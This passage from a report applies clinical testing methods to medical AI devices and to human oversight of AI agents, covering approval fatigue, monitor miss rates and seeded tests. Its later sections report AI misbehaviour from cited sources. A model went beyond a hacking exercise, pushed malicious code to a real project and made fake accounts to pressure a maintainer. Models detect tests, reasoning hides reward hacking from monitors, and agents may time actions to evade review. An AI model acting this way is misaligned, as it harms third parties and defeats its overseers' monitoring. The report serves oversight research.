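The numbers of AI trials and AI devices are both rising. *Beyond the Growth* reports that researchers worldwide registered about ten AI trials a year from 2017 to 2019 and 96 a year from 2020 to 2024. The FDA authorised an average of 264 AI devices a year from 2023 to 2025, according to AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals*. Even if each of those trials had tested a different new device, most new devices would not have been tested in a trial.

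### What US regulators require

Most AI devices reach the US market through the 510(k) route, in which the maker shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. Of the 903 devices in the RAPS count, 877 came this way. Another 22 used De Novo, a route for new kinds of device. That leaves four for all other routes, including premarket approval, which requires clinical evidence of safety and effectiveness.

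Equivalence is a reasonable test for a small change to a low-risk product. It works less well for an oversight tool, because two programs with the same accuracy can have very different effects if one interrupts staff and the other waits for them to look. Abulibdeh and colleagues also point out that many of the older devices were never rigorously tested, so a new device judged equivalent to one of them can lack the same evidence. The FDA recommends prospective trials in its guidance but does not generally require them.

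Regulators may still monitor AI devices that have no published trials. The FDA collects reports of problems from manufacturers, and some of its monitoring isn't public. Abulibdeh and colleagues cite a study of 950 AI devices in which 6% had a recall, nearly half of them within a year of clearance. Monitoring catches some faults, but only after hospitals have started using the device.

The FDA also lets companies plan for software updates. In a predetermined change control plan, a company describes the changes it expects to make and how it will test them. If the FDA accepts the plan, the company can make those changes without applying again. IntuitionLabs dates the FDA's final guidance on these plans to August 2025. According to AI Health Global, PathAI's AISight Dx, which pathologists use for diagnosis, received clearance with such a plan in June 2025.

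These plans let companies fix known weaknesses without months of delay. But an update can pass every accuracy test in the plan and still change how people work, for example by doubling the number of flags. A good plan would therefore limit changes in the number of flags as well as in accuracy, and require a new live check when an update exceeds that limit.

Abulibdeh and colleagues want regulators to make staged testing compulsory. The first phase would be a test on varied stored data before clearance. The second would be a study of at least 500 patients in real clinical work, around the time of clearance. The third would be a trial of at least 2,000 patients at several centres, measuring outcomes such as deaths or readmissions. McCradden separately told Adelaide University that silent trials should become mandatory.

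The proposed minimum of 2,000 patients is too low for many tools. Split into two equal groups, it would give an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the death rate from 10% to about 6.5%. If the bad outcome affects only 2% of patients, the rate would have to fall to about 0.6% for the trial to have the same chance of detecting the change. The AI Consult trial had more than four times as many patients, and it was still unclear afterwards whether the tool had a modest benefit. A fixed minimum could lead companies to run trials that meet the rule but are too small to show whether their tools help. Regulators should instead require each company to state the smallest benefit that would matter and run a trial large enough to detect it.

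### Cost, delay and changing software

Companies have little financial reason to run trials. Abulibdeh and colleagues note that investors reward FDA clearance, and that insurers pay for cleared devices whether or not they improve outcomes. US insurers spent $400 million a year on computer-aided detection for mammograms, enough to fund a great deal of research.

Delay can also harm patients if the tool works. The best way to limit it is to make the early stages quick and save large trials for tools that pass them. *AI as an intervention* recommends silent trials partly because randomised trials are expensive. Hospitals can also randomise the order of a rollout they would have staggered anyway, much as the Saudi sepsis trial did. Not every tool needs its own trial. A program that sorts a reading list needs less scrutiny than one that tells doctors which patients can go home.

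A harder problem is that the software may be out of date by the time a trial ends. Developers could freeze it for two years, but patients would then get an inferior version, and if they kept updating it, the result would be an average over several versions. Many studies don't make clear which version they tested. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* looked at 131 studies of eye-imaging tools and found that only 27% gave the model version.

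An old trial can still provide useful evidence about a new version if the alerts, the staff's tasks and the treatment have stayed much the same. Researchers could repeat the offline test and a short silent trial after each update, and run a new live study only when the update changes what staff see or do. This would not prove that the new version helps patients, but it would be much better than testing every update as a new product, which few hospitals could afford, or assuming that the original trial stays valid for ever.

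### Unpublished results

Published trials may give too favourable a picture because failed trials are less likely to be published. TranspariMED's *Cochrane review* describes an analysis of 165,135 clinical trials of all kinds, in which 47% never made their results public. If the same were true of AI trials, there would be about 76 unpublished trials in addition to the 86 that Han and colleagues found. The overall success rate would be 43% if all the unpublished trials had failed, 62% if four in ten had succeeded, and 90% in the unlikely case that all had succeeded.

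The 47% figure may not apply to AI trials, but there are signs of the same problem. *Artificial intelligence in neurovascular surgery* found only a handful of studies that openly reported negative or null findings. Han and colleagues also consider publication bias likely. Of the 16 trials in their review with an unfavourable main result, eight reported a significant improvement in some other measure, which can make a failed trial sound like a success.

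Registering trials publicly before they start would let outsiders see which trials never reported results and whether the main measure had changed. Registration is at least as important for silent trials, because a hospital that drops a tool after a poor silent trial has little reason to write a paper about it, and the next hospital may then buy the same tool. The failed hydronephrosis trial became public in a paper that could also report a successful repair.

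### Correct warnings that nobody sees

The main ethical objection to a silent trial is that the tool may log a correct warning that the clinician never sees, and the patient may then come to harm. Something similar happened at Penda, where a young adult with chest pain died after a visit in which the clinician could not see the tool's red alerts.

One defence of silent trials is that patients get the same care as they would if the hospital had never installed the tool. Nobody yet knows whether showing the flags would do more good than harm, so a correct flag in the log is not necessarily a missed chance to help. In the invented example of 10,000 cases, a silent trial would log 180 correct flags. If staff catch half of those errors unaided, 90 of the flags would concern errors that nobody corrected. Showing staff the flags would not have added 90 corrections, though, because in that example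 they corrected about 92 errors in total when they could see the flags, compared with 100 before they had the tool.

This defence weakens as evidence accumulates. If the log shows that a tool reliably finds a treatable condition that staff often miss, the hospital should start a live study instead of collecting more silent data. Researchers can prevent needless delay by setting the trial's length in advance and having someone independent review the results partway through. Outside review also matters before the trial starts. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* says silent studies in the US usually qualify for a faster form of ethics review. The reviewers must still decide whether the tool legally counts as a medical device, which would bring further oversight.

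The problem is more serious when someone sees the warnings as they happen. In the plan by Tonekaboni and colleagues, a trainee could be standing beside a child whom the model rates as high-risk. If the trainee also thinks the child is in danger, keeping quiet to protect the data would be indefensible. A protocol should require evaluators to alert the clinical team whenever their own examination worries them, and to record that they did so, so that the researchers can analyse those cases separately. A high score from the model alone is a weaker reason to alert the team, because the trial is meant to test whether such scores are informative.

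Some warnings are still useful weeks later. A sepsis alert is worthless by the following week, but doctors can often still treat a cancer that radiologists overlooked last month. During a silent trial of mammography software, a separate radiologist could review the highest-scoring cases that nobody had recalled, and invite women back if the images looked suspicious. This would take little extra work, because the records would already contain the software's score and the original decision. The researchers would still have to follow up the women with low scores to learn which cancers the software had missed.

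## How people oversee AI agents in practice

An AI agent can take hundreds of actions in a session, and many of them take effect immediately. A person can oversee this work by approving each action, responding when an automated monitor flags one, or reviewing the finished result. The evidence on how well people do this comes mainly from company data, surveys and short experiments, and is much thinner than the evidence from medicine.

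### Three ways to oversee an agent

| Arrangement | What developers can measure offline | Human response left out |
|---|---|---|
| A person approves each action | Whether the software asks about the right actions | Whether the person reads the request and refuses a harmful one |
| A monitor passes suspicious actions to a person | Shares of harmful and harmless actions that it flags | Whether the person makes the right decision, and how fast |
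| A person reviews finished work | Whether the agent did the task, and whether the record shows every change | Whether the reviewer notices a harmful change while it is still reversible |

Many products combine these arrangements. OpenAI's Operator, for example, asks for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, requires the user to watch it work on sensitive sites such as email, and declines some high-risk tasks (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026). Software kits for building agents provide a way to pause an agent before it acts, but according to *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026), developers usually decide by intuition which actions should trigger the pause.

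Developers test automated monitors more thoroughly. Anthropic reports that the fast first stage of Claude Code's two-stage monitor misses 6.6% of risky actions and wrongly flags 8.5% of harmless ones. The second stage rechecks the flagged actions, which brings the overall rates to the 17% missed and 0.4% wrongly flagged given earlier. If people had to handle the first stage's flags themselves, they would see about 21 times as many false ones as the full monitor produces, so the first stage's greater sensitivity would help only if they still paid attention.

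Some monitors check an agent's activity after it has happened, so the speed of the human response matters too. *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* (Rein, 2026) links to an OpenAI report on an agent that reached an external chatbot. OpenAI's monitor flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. The company stopped the run two and a half hours after that. An offline test would have recorded the correct flag but not the delay.

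*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) presents a file system for reviewing finished work. It holds an agent's changes until the user accepts them. In eight of 11 test tasks with hidden destructive side effects, the agents noticed and undid the damage. In the other three, the changes stayed on hold for the user to reject, but that result doesn't show how many users would spot the problem.

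### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue is a decline in attention as permission requests pile up, much like alert fatigue among clinicians. Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Most of the commands are probably safe, so a careful person would also approve nearly all of them, and the approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. The same users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes before starting work, so they don't approve everything, but they may reject a plan simply because they want the job done differently.

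The experiment with planted dangerous commands is better evidence. Testers refused about 17% of the planted commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the comparison is between different people. Anthropic does not say whether it chose the timing at random. The testers were also not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real user.

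Fatigue can explain the fall from 17% to 5%, but the testers were already approving about five in six dangerous commands near the start. Some may have arrived with the habit of clicking "approve". Others may not have recognised the danger, in which case fewer prompts would not have helped them.

The results also show that a person backing up the monitor might add little. The monitor missed 116 of the 1,053 commands, and the testers refused only six of those (5%), compared with 137 of the 937 it caught (15%). The commands the monitor missed were apparently harder for people to catch too, as with the difficult cancers in the mammogram studies.

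In August 2026, Anthropic made the monitor the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Its experiment provides little evidence about that kind of review, since an engineer responsible for a live database has much more reason to read the command.

### When asking less could be safer

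If attention is limited, asking about every action can let more harm through than asking about some of them. Turan shows this with a model of a reviewer who gets tired. The reviewer's chance of catching a dangerous action depends on ℓ, the number of requests so far, and on C, the number the reviewer can handle before tiring:

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

The reviewer catches every dangerous action up to request C. After that, the chance of catching one falls by two percentage points with each request until it reaches 20%, where it stays.

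Suppose an agent takes 200 actions, ten of them dangerous and spread evenly through the day, and C is 25. A reviewer who sees all 200 will catch about four of the ten, because most of the dangerous actions come after the reviewer has tired. Suppose instead that a filter sends the reviewer only 40 actions, including nine of the dangerous ones. The reviewer is still fairly fresh at the end and catches eight or nine.

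The filter helps only because it can tell dangerous actions from safe ones. If it picked its 40 actions at random, they would include only about two of the ten dangerous ones, and the reviewer would have no chance to catch the rest. In this model, a tired reviewer is always better than no reviewer.

Turan applied the model to 125 example actions, using a language model as the filter:

| Requests before tiring (C) | Safest share of actions to ask about | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through when asking about all |
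|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Turan makes clear that this result comes from a model, which assumes how quickly the reviewer tires, and not from a study of people. The optimal shares of actions to send for review are also no guide for a real product. Turan thought a person should approve or block two-thirds of the example actions, so a good filter would have to send most of them to the reviewer. Dangerous actions are much rarer in ordinary work, so the safest share would probably be much lower.

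Anthropic's results are even further from the assumption that a fresh reviewer catches everything. If people catch 17% of dangerous commands at the start, showing them fewer prompts can't help much unless it also makes them read the remaining ones more carefully.

### Letting users write the rules

Another way to reduce prompts is to let users make some decisions in advance. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 US adults who did not work in the software industry. Each supervised an AI assistant through the same simulated day of 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the assigned tasks, such as booking a ride to the airport. The other seven, which Yan calls overreach, went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions or buying a lounge pass.

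One group decided on every action. A second group decided on ten actions that a language model had forwarded to them, including all seven cases of overreach. The third group wrote four rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private information.

| | Approve every action | Model passes on some actions | User-written rules |
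|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Average number of prompts | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Overreaching actions approved when asked | 96 of 238 (40.3%) | 142 of 308 (46.1%) | 133 of 199 (66.8%) |
| Overreaching actions that went ahead | 40.3% | 46.1% | 60.4% |

The group with rules blocked the least overreach. After adjustment, it blocked 20.1 percentage points less than the group that decided on everything (confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1) and 14.5 points less than the second group. The 14.5-point difference was no longer statistically significant after a correction for multiple comparisons. Participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions still came back to them as prompts.

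Yan warns against reading the three approval rates as evidence that writing rules makes people more willing to approve. The first two groups had to decide on all seven overreaching actions, but people in the third group saw a prompt only if they had chosen "ask". Anyone strongly opposed to a type of action could choose "never", which left the more willing people to answer the prompts.

This selection probably doesn't explain the whole difference. In the third group, 46 overreaching actions never reached a prompt. Even if participants would have refused all 46, they would still have approved 133 of 245, or 54%. That is higher than in either of the other groups, though the gap with the second group would be small enough to be due to chance. The groups also differed in the number of prompts and in how much thought participants had given to permissions beforehand. Yan also assigned some late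 recruits to the third group without randomising them, though that group still blocked the least overreach when Yan left those recruits out. The experiment can't show which of these differences mattered.

In the second group, the model's offline score was a poor guide to how well it protected people. The model flagged every case of overreach, so its sensitivity was 100%, and it wrongly flagged only three of the 11 necessary actions. Yet people refused only 54% of the overreaching actions it passed to them, while people who had no filter refused 60%. In the inequality for whether a tool helps, s was 1 and c was 0.54.

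Some of these approvals were reasonable. Nearly everyone, for example, let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight. But in the third group, 56 of the prompts were for actions that the participant had earlier said the assistant should never take, and participants approved 24 of them. The day was simulated, with no money or data at risk, so people may have been more permissive than they would be at home.

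### Reports of damaged files

Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, of coding agents misusing files. Of these, 158 described actual harm, and the rest described a demonstrated attack or a weakness in the software. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of the 290. In 80 reports, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, some of which are also among the 80, the approval prompt did not give the user enough information to judge the action.

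The 31 reports of unclear prompts show that inattention is only part of the problem. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code is in that file to run. Even a well-rested reviewer could read every word of the prompt and still not know what the command would do.

The reports can't show how often human approval fails, because people write about an agent that wiped their drive but rarely about an approval prompt that led them to stop one. The 105 reports also don't show that users were mainly to blame, since the researchers often found several causes in the same report. Mistakes by the AI model contributed to 168 reports, and failures in the surrounding software contributed to 218.

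The study also gives a reason not to rely only on reviewing finished work. Where the reports made it clear, 83% of users noticed the harm immediately, but 40% of the harm was impossible to undo. The share of users who notice harm immediately is probably lower for agents in general, because harm that nobody notices rarely gets reported.

### What practitioners say they do

In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115 about how they grant permissions. Of the 107 who answered the questions on permission requests, 47.7% said they read them carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. The researchers think the real share is higher, since people were describing their own behaviour.

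Anthropic's experiment gives some reason to doubt the 47.7% as well. If nearly half of its testers had read each prompt carefully and understood it, the group should have refused far more than 13.6% of the dangerous commands. But Salerno and colleagues relied on volunteers, who may have had stronger views about permissions than most users, whereas Anthropic's testers were doing paid tasks in someone else's test environment.

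Practitioners also said they check riskier requests more carefully. About 77% do so when a request would let an agent write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 64% do so when a request is unexpected. This habit is sensible if risky requests look risky, but it would not help much with the setup file.

The same person may also oversee agents differently on different days. In the survey, 69% said they interrupt or redirect agents during the work, 52% said they check the result at the end, and 40% said they let agents run with little monitoring, so many must have chosen more than one answer. One interviewee said that, with three hours to deliver some work, they read none of the code and only tested that it ran. A company that offers a good review screen therefore can't assume people will use it under a deadline.

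### Experienced users approve less and interrupt more

The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports on usage data that Anthropic published in February 2026. In these data, new users of Claude Code let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. After about 750 sessions, the share is over 40%. But experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of work steps compared with about 5% for new users.

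The growth in automatic approval could mean that people become less careful when nothing goes wrong. It could also mean that they learn where their attention is useful, so they stop checking routine commands and step in when the agent heads in the wrong direction. Bengio and colleagues favour the second explanation and conclude that oversight changes form with experience but does not disappear.

The increase in interruptions supports that view less than it seems to. Someone who approves each action can stop the agent by refusing, but someone who has turned off approval prompts has to interrupt it, so interruptions would rise even if experienced users watched no more closely than before. They may also interrupt for reasons unrelated to safety, such as changing their minds about what they want.

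The rise in automatic approval is ambiguous too. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (The Greek Courier, 2026), which reproduces Anthropic's text, notes that Claude Code required manual approval by default at the time, so some people may have changed a setting they never liked. Those who reached 750 sessions may also have trusted the agent more from the start than those who gave up early.

Both readings are probably true of many users. People seem to pay little attention to routine-looking prompts and more to plans and obviously risky requests. This works well unless a harmful action looks routine. Counts of approvals and interruptions can't show whether experienced users are safer overall. To find that out, Anthropic would need to compare how many harmful actions experienced and new users stop before any damage is done.

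### What an outside review could establish

Outsiders have even less evidence about how AI companies oversee the agents their own staff use. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) describes several layers of internal monitoring, including automated checks after agents act, tests of those checks, reviews of proposed code changes, and software that blocks some actions. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed the part of the report on misalignment, in which AI systems pursue goals their developers did not intend.

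*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) gives METR's best guess that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm low. The reviewers based this view more on the models' limited abilities than on the company's safeguards. They had read the internal version of the report, and examples missing from the public version led them to think that the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public version would probably have trusted the monitoring too much.

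The reviewers also had limited access. They worked only from Anthropic's report and describe their review as "relatively lightweight". They could judge whether the company's argument was coherent and whether its examples supported it, but they could not check the examples against the original logs or watch staff respond to a flag.

Anthropic also had the right to veto or redact the review. It made no redactions, and Jurkovic and colleagues say none of their conclusions changed before publication. A right of veto still makes a set of published reviews harder to interpret, because readers would not see any that a company had blocked. METR expects different terms in future because Anthropic has announced greater access for independent evaluators.

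## Which clinical testing methods suit frontier AI oversight

Medicine built its sequence of tests because tools with good scores on stored cases kept disappointing on the ward. The evidence on AI agents is thinner but points the same way. In Yan's experiment, for example, a model flagged every overreaching action, and people still approved nearly half of them. The case for using clinical methods to test oversight of frontier AI, meaning the most capable current systems, rests on four claims:

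- The harm that an oversight tool prevents depends on the tool and the people together.
- Offline tests leave the people out.
- Testing in stages shows what people do, at an acceptable cost.
- Overseeing AI systems is similar enough to overseeing clinical work for the same methods to apply.

### How well the four claims hold

When a monitor only advises, the result clearly depends on people. It depends on them less when the monitor blocks actions by itself and brings in a person only after repeated blocks, as Claude Code's does. But the result then also depends on how the agent responds to a block. If the monitor blocks a deletion and the agent does the same damage through a script that the monitor allows, a test on single commands would still count the blocked deletion as a success. A blocking monitor therefore needs live testing too, even if no person is involved.

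Offline tests leave people out almost by definition. Researchers can ask people to judge stored cases, but the mammogram studies suggest that people behave differently when nothing is at stake.

The evidence for staging consists of cases in which an early stage exposed a fault, such as the image format in Toronto or the slow responses at Penda. It doesn't include a comparison between organisations that test in stages and those that don't. Staging should take less effort with AI agents than in hospitals, because the agents' actions already pass through software that can record them. The case for staging is weakest for slow effects such as loss of skill, which can appear long after a tool has passed every test.

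Most serious objections to using clinical testing methods concern whether AI oversight is similar enough to medicine. An AI system may change its behavior in response to being tested or monitored, the worst harms are too rare to study in a trial, and models change within weeks.

### When the watched system responds

An AI agent may act differently if it detects a test, whereas a tumour doesn't change when a radiologist gets new software. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, gave Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network and left internet access on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. AISI (2026) reports that in the worst case, the model submitted malicious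 code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer. No real-world harm resulted.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, then tested eight models in 100 simulated scenarios of the same kind. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, and the later Mythos 5.1 did so in 0.3%. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in its written reasoning in only 2% of runs, but the newer Anthropic models raised it much more often, so they may be better behaved or better at recognising tests.

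Tests can also overstate how badly a model would behave in real use. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attempted delivery in 32% of runs, but in 89% it stated that its tool results were fabricated. It might have been more careful if it had believed the targets were real. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model suspects a simulation. That is sensible because some models also state that they are in a simulation in real use. A good result from a model that suspects a test is harder to interpret.

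An agent's reasoning can also mislead a monitor that reads it. The AISI researchers replayed the incident in a simulation and added up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. Mythos 5 continued the attack in every run, even though, when given enough of this evidence and asked separately, it usually said that an attack would harm a real person. It often gave poor reasons for continuing. For instance, it saw a file of instructions for an AI assistant and inferred that the maintainer was an AI. Järviniemi and colleagues cite Anthropic's conclusion that its own offline monitor would probably have missed a similar incident because the model's reasoning made its actions seem acceptable. Claude Code's monitor doesn't read the agent's explanation, so it can't be misled this way, but it also misses any admission of intent.

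Training can make the problem worse. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes Google's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), which describes a small training run, not part of any released model, that put pressure on what the model wrote in its reasoning. Google looked for reward hacking, which means getting a good score through a shortcut instead of doing the task properly. Signs of hacking in the model's solutions became 26% more common, while words about hacking in its reasoning became 61% less common. The share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without this pressure, mentions stayed roughly constant.

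A monitor that counted those words would have recorded a large improvement while the behaviour got worse. If hacks themselves rose by 26%, unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled. The problem is milder in medicine. Penda's clinicians may have learned to write fuller notes to avoid red alerts, but no automated training process rewarded them for avoiding alerts.

These findings are a bigger problem for tests of an agent's behaviour than for tests of its oversight. To learn whether a monitor and its users would catch a dangerous command, a company can show them a prepared one without involving the agent, so the agent has no chance to recognise the test. Running the monitor silently on ordinary work also avoids the artificial scenarios that make some tests recognisable.

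The results would still apply only to commands like those in the test. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) suggests that an agent that can predict what people won't inspect could choose plans, explanations or timing that hide a problem. A company can prepare for this by asking specialists to write disguised commands. It should also keep at least one monitor's output out of the agent's training, so that the agent has less opportunity to learn to avoid that monitor.

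### Harms too rare for a trial

Suppose an agent destroys a live database once in 100,000 sessions and a monitor would halve that rate. A randomised trial would need about 4.7 million sessions in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

Some incidents are far rarer. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million transcripts for cases like four known ones in which Claude models broke into outside systems during tests. An automated scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four known cases and no others of similar severity. If four in 481 million were the true rate, a trial would need nearly six billion transcripts per group to detect a halving of that rate. The rate in ordinary use could be very different, because all four cases occurred in tests run by one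 outside partner, with an internet connection that should have been off.

Large logs help find incidents, but they have limits. At one minute each, the 9.2 million flagged transcripts would have taken one person about 77 years of full-time work, so Anthropic had to rely on an AI reviewer that could make mistakes. Anthropic's earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed a set with internet access that contained the fourth incident. Logs also can't show how a reviewer would have responded to a flag that nobody sent.

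Medical researchers study rare outcomes by measuring more common ones. Developers can do the same by counting minor damage or by testing whether reviewers catch dangerous commands planted for the purpose. In both fields, improvement on the common measure may not carry over to the outcome that matters. At Penda, treatment errors fell in one study, but treatment failures didn't clearly fall in the next. Similarly, reviewers who reliably stop accidental deletions might still miss an agent that deliberately copies secret data. Clinical methods can measure how well oversight works on known kinds of failure, but they can't establish that a catastrophe is unlikely. To establish that, companies also need strict limits on what an agent can access, which work even if nobody notices a problem.

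### Models that change within weeks

A two-year trial is of little use for a model that its developer replaces after two months. But a large developer can collect thousands of permission decisions in a day, so many oversight tests can finish before the next update. As with clinical software, an update usually needs a new test with people only if it changes what they see or do.

An update to the agent may require both, even if the monitor and screen stay the same. Anthropic's monitor lets through 17% of risky actions and wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless ones. If one action in 1,000 is risky, about 17% of the monitor's blocks are correct. If a new version of the agent is safer, and only one action in 10,000 is risky, only 2% of blocks would be correct. People who see those blocks could reasonably start dismissing them.

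The rate can also rise. In the AISI scenarios, Claude Opus 4.8 attempted delivery in 8% of runs, compared with 60% for the more capable Mythos 5. A company that switched from Opus 4.8 to Mythos 5 without retesting would be relying on evidence from a model that behaved very differently.

### Silent running

Silent running suits AI oversight well. A company can run a new monitor alongside its current one, on the same actions, and compare what each one flags. Users keep their existing protection, which removes much of the ethical difficulty that silent trials raise in hospitals.

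Finding the new monitor's misses is harder. If one action in 1,000 is risky and the monitor misses 17% of those, only about one unflagged action in 5,900 is a miss, so staff who checked unflagged actions at random would find very few. They should instead check more of the actions that the monitor nearly flagged, that another monitor flagged, or that involved access to live systems. They should also check a small random sample in case all the monitors have the same weakness.

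The company also needs a rule for what counts as risky. Turan had a language model play three reviewers with different attitudes and label the same 125 actions. The pragmatic reviewer rated 87 as safe, and the cautious one rated 45. Agreement among the three was moderate (a kappa of 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). Human reviewers may agree more or less than this, but if a company lets one person decide the right answers, its miss rate could be very different from what another person's labels would give.

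If a silent monitor flags something serious and still in progress, staff should act on it and record that they did.

### Small live studies

Mitchell and colleagues propose several ways for small live studies to measure whether people are still paying attention. Most of the warning signs of inattention also have a harmless explanation.

| Measure | Warning sign | Possible harmless explanation |
|---|---|---|
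| Review time | Reviews get shorter while approvals stay level, or complex actions get no extra time | The reviewer has learned which actions are routine |
| Override rate | The reviewer disagrees with the agent less and less | The agent has improved |
| Evidence-seeking | The reviewer doesn't ask for more information when the stakes rise | The request already contains enough |
| Planted errors, or "canaries" | The reviewer approves a known error | Nobody could have spotted it from the request |
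| Audits of past decisions | A later reviewer disagrees | The later reviewer had more time, or knew the outcome |

Planted errors are the most useful of these because the company knows the right answer in advance. It can also use them to check whether the other measures reflect how well reviewers catch errors. If reviewers who miss planted errors spend at least as much time on each request as those who catch them, the company has little reason to track review time.

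Mitchell and colleagues warn that this kind of monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that people may aim for the measure instead of the goal. A developer whose manager rewards long reviews can leave a request open while doing something else. Companies should therefore report results for groups, keep them out of performance reviews, and avoid setting targets for review time or refusals.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that overseeing automated systems wears down the attention and skill that oversight requires. They consider the objection that these effects are modest and people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They answer that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, while an agent takes actions that the person must authorise. That difference is real, but it doesn't show how large the decline is, and the mixed colonoscopy results are a reason not to assume a large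 one. Testing the same reviewers on planted errors over several months would give better evidence, especially alongside a group that works without the agent.

### Seeded test cases

A seeded test case is a known problem that evaluators place among real cases. Airports have long used them in threat image projection, where an X-ray machine adds a picture of a weapon or bomb to the image of a real bag and afterwards shows the screener whether they found it.

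Hofer and Schwaninger (2005), in *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance*, found that measuring one screener's performance reliably requires results from many images. They also recommend a large image library that represents the real threats. The same limits apply to testing developers who review an agent's commands. If a developer catches 16 of 20 seeded commands, the 95% confidence interval for their catch rate runs from about 56% to 94%, which is too wide to distinguish a careful reviewer from a mediocre one.

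Seeded test cases can also change the attention they are meant to measure. *Prevalence Effects in Newly Trained Airport Checkpoint Screeners* (Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues, 2013) tested 125 new US airport screeners on simulated bags. They found a larger share of threats when half the bags contained one than when at most one in 20 did. After the run with many threats, in which they also got feedback, they did better when threats were rare than they had at the start. The screeners were taking a final assessment, so it isn't clear how long the improvement would last at work.

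People tend to miss more targets when targets are rare, which is called the prevalence effect. A company therefore shouldn't use seeds (dangerous commands planted as tests) to approve a monitor and then remove them. One seed in 200 requests is probably far more than the natural rate of dangerous commands, so reviewers may miss more real ones once the seeds are gone. If the company keeps seeding at the same rate, any extra attention the seeds prompt will continue to help reviewers catch real dangerous commands.

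A fake request seeded into a coding agent's work has to fit the agent's current task, or reviewers will learn to recognise the fakes. Approving it must do nothing, and the software should reveal that it was fake as soon as the reviewer responds, so that the user doesn't redirect the agent because of something it never did. Reviewers should know that seeds exist, but not when they will appear. The company should also keep responses to seeds out of the agent's training data, because approved seeds could teach the agent that dangerous commands are acceptable.

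### Randomised withholding

A company could test whether flags help in real work by hiding some at random, but it should do this only for actions it can reverse. Editing a file with a saved earlier version might qualify, but sending an email, publishing data, changing a password or deleting a live database would not. In Zhong and colleagues' collection of reports, 40% of the harm was irreversible, so this rule would exclude many of the most important cases from the test.

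Holding changes until the user accepts them, as Zhong and colleagues' file system does, would make more actions eligible for the test. The tool could hide a flag to measure whether the user notices the problem unaided, then show it before the changes become permanent to limit the damage.

Results for reversible actions may not apply to irreversible ones. A flag may add less if users already check irreversible actions more carefully, or more if they find those actions harder to judge. Seeded cases are the safer way to study irreversible actions. Withholding flags is also a poor way to study very rare harms because it requires a large sample.

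### Simulated users

Companies would save time and money if language models could simulate the reviewers, but a study of medical chatbots gives a reason for caution. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2025) gave 1,298 people written medical scenarios and asked what condition might be responsible and what to do about it. Some used one of three language models, and a control group used any source they liked.

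| | Identified a relevant condition |
|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% |
| Simulated users with the models | 60.7% |
| People with the models | less than 34.5% |

People with a chatbot did no better than the control group. They often left out important symptoms or failed to pick the right answer from the chatbot's suggestions. The simulated users came closer to the real result than the models alone did, but they still succeeded far more often than real users, so relying on them would have greatly overestimated how many people the chatbots would help.

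The study's participants were asking for advice rather than checking an agent's work, and it used models from 2024, so newer models may imitate people better. But a simulated reviewer would need to reproduce the effects of boredom, deadlines and the wish to finish a task, and there is little data on those effects. Turan, for example, had to assume how quickly a reviewer tires.

Simulated users can still find confusing screens, missing information and software faults before any person sees them. But a company should not use them to estimate how many dangerous actions people will catch until it has shown that they predict the results of several studies with people, including studies that were not used to build the simulation.

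### Existing staged schemes

The closest public scheme to clinical testing is Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched in 2024. It evaluates AI applications at three levels: model testing, red-teaming (in which people try to make the system fail) and field testing with ordinary users, whom offline tests omit.

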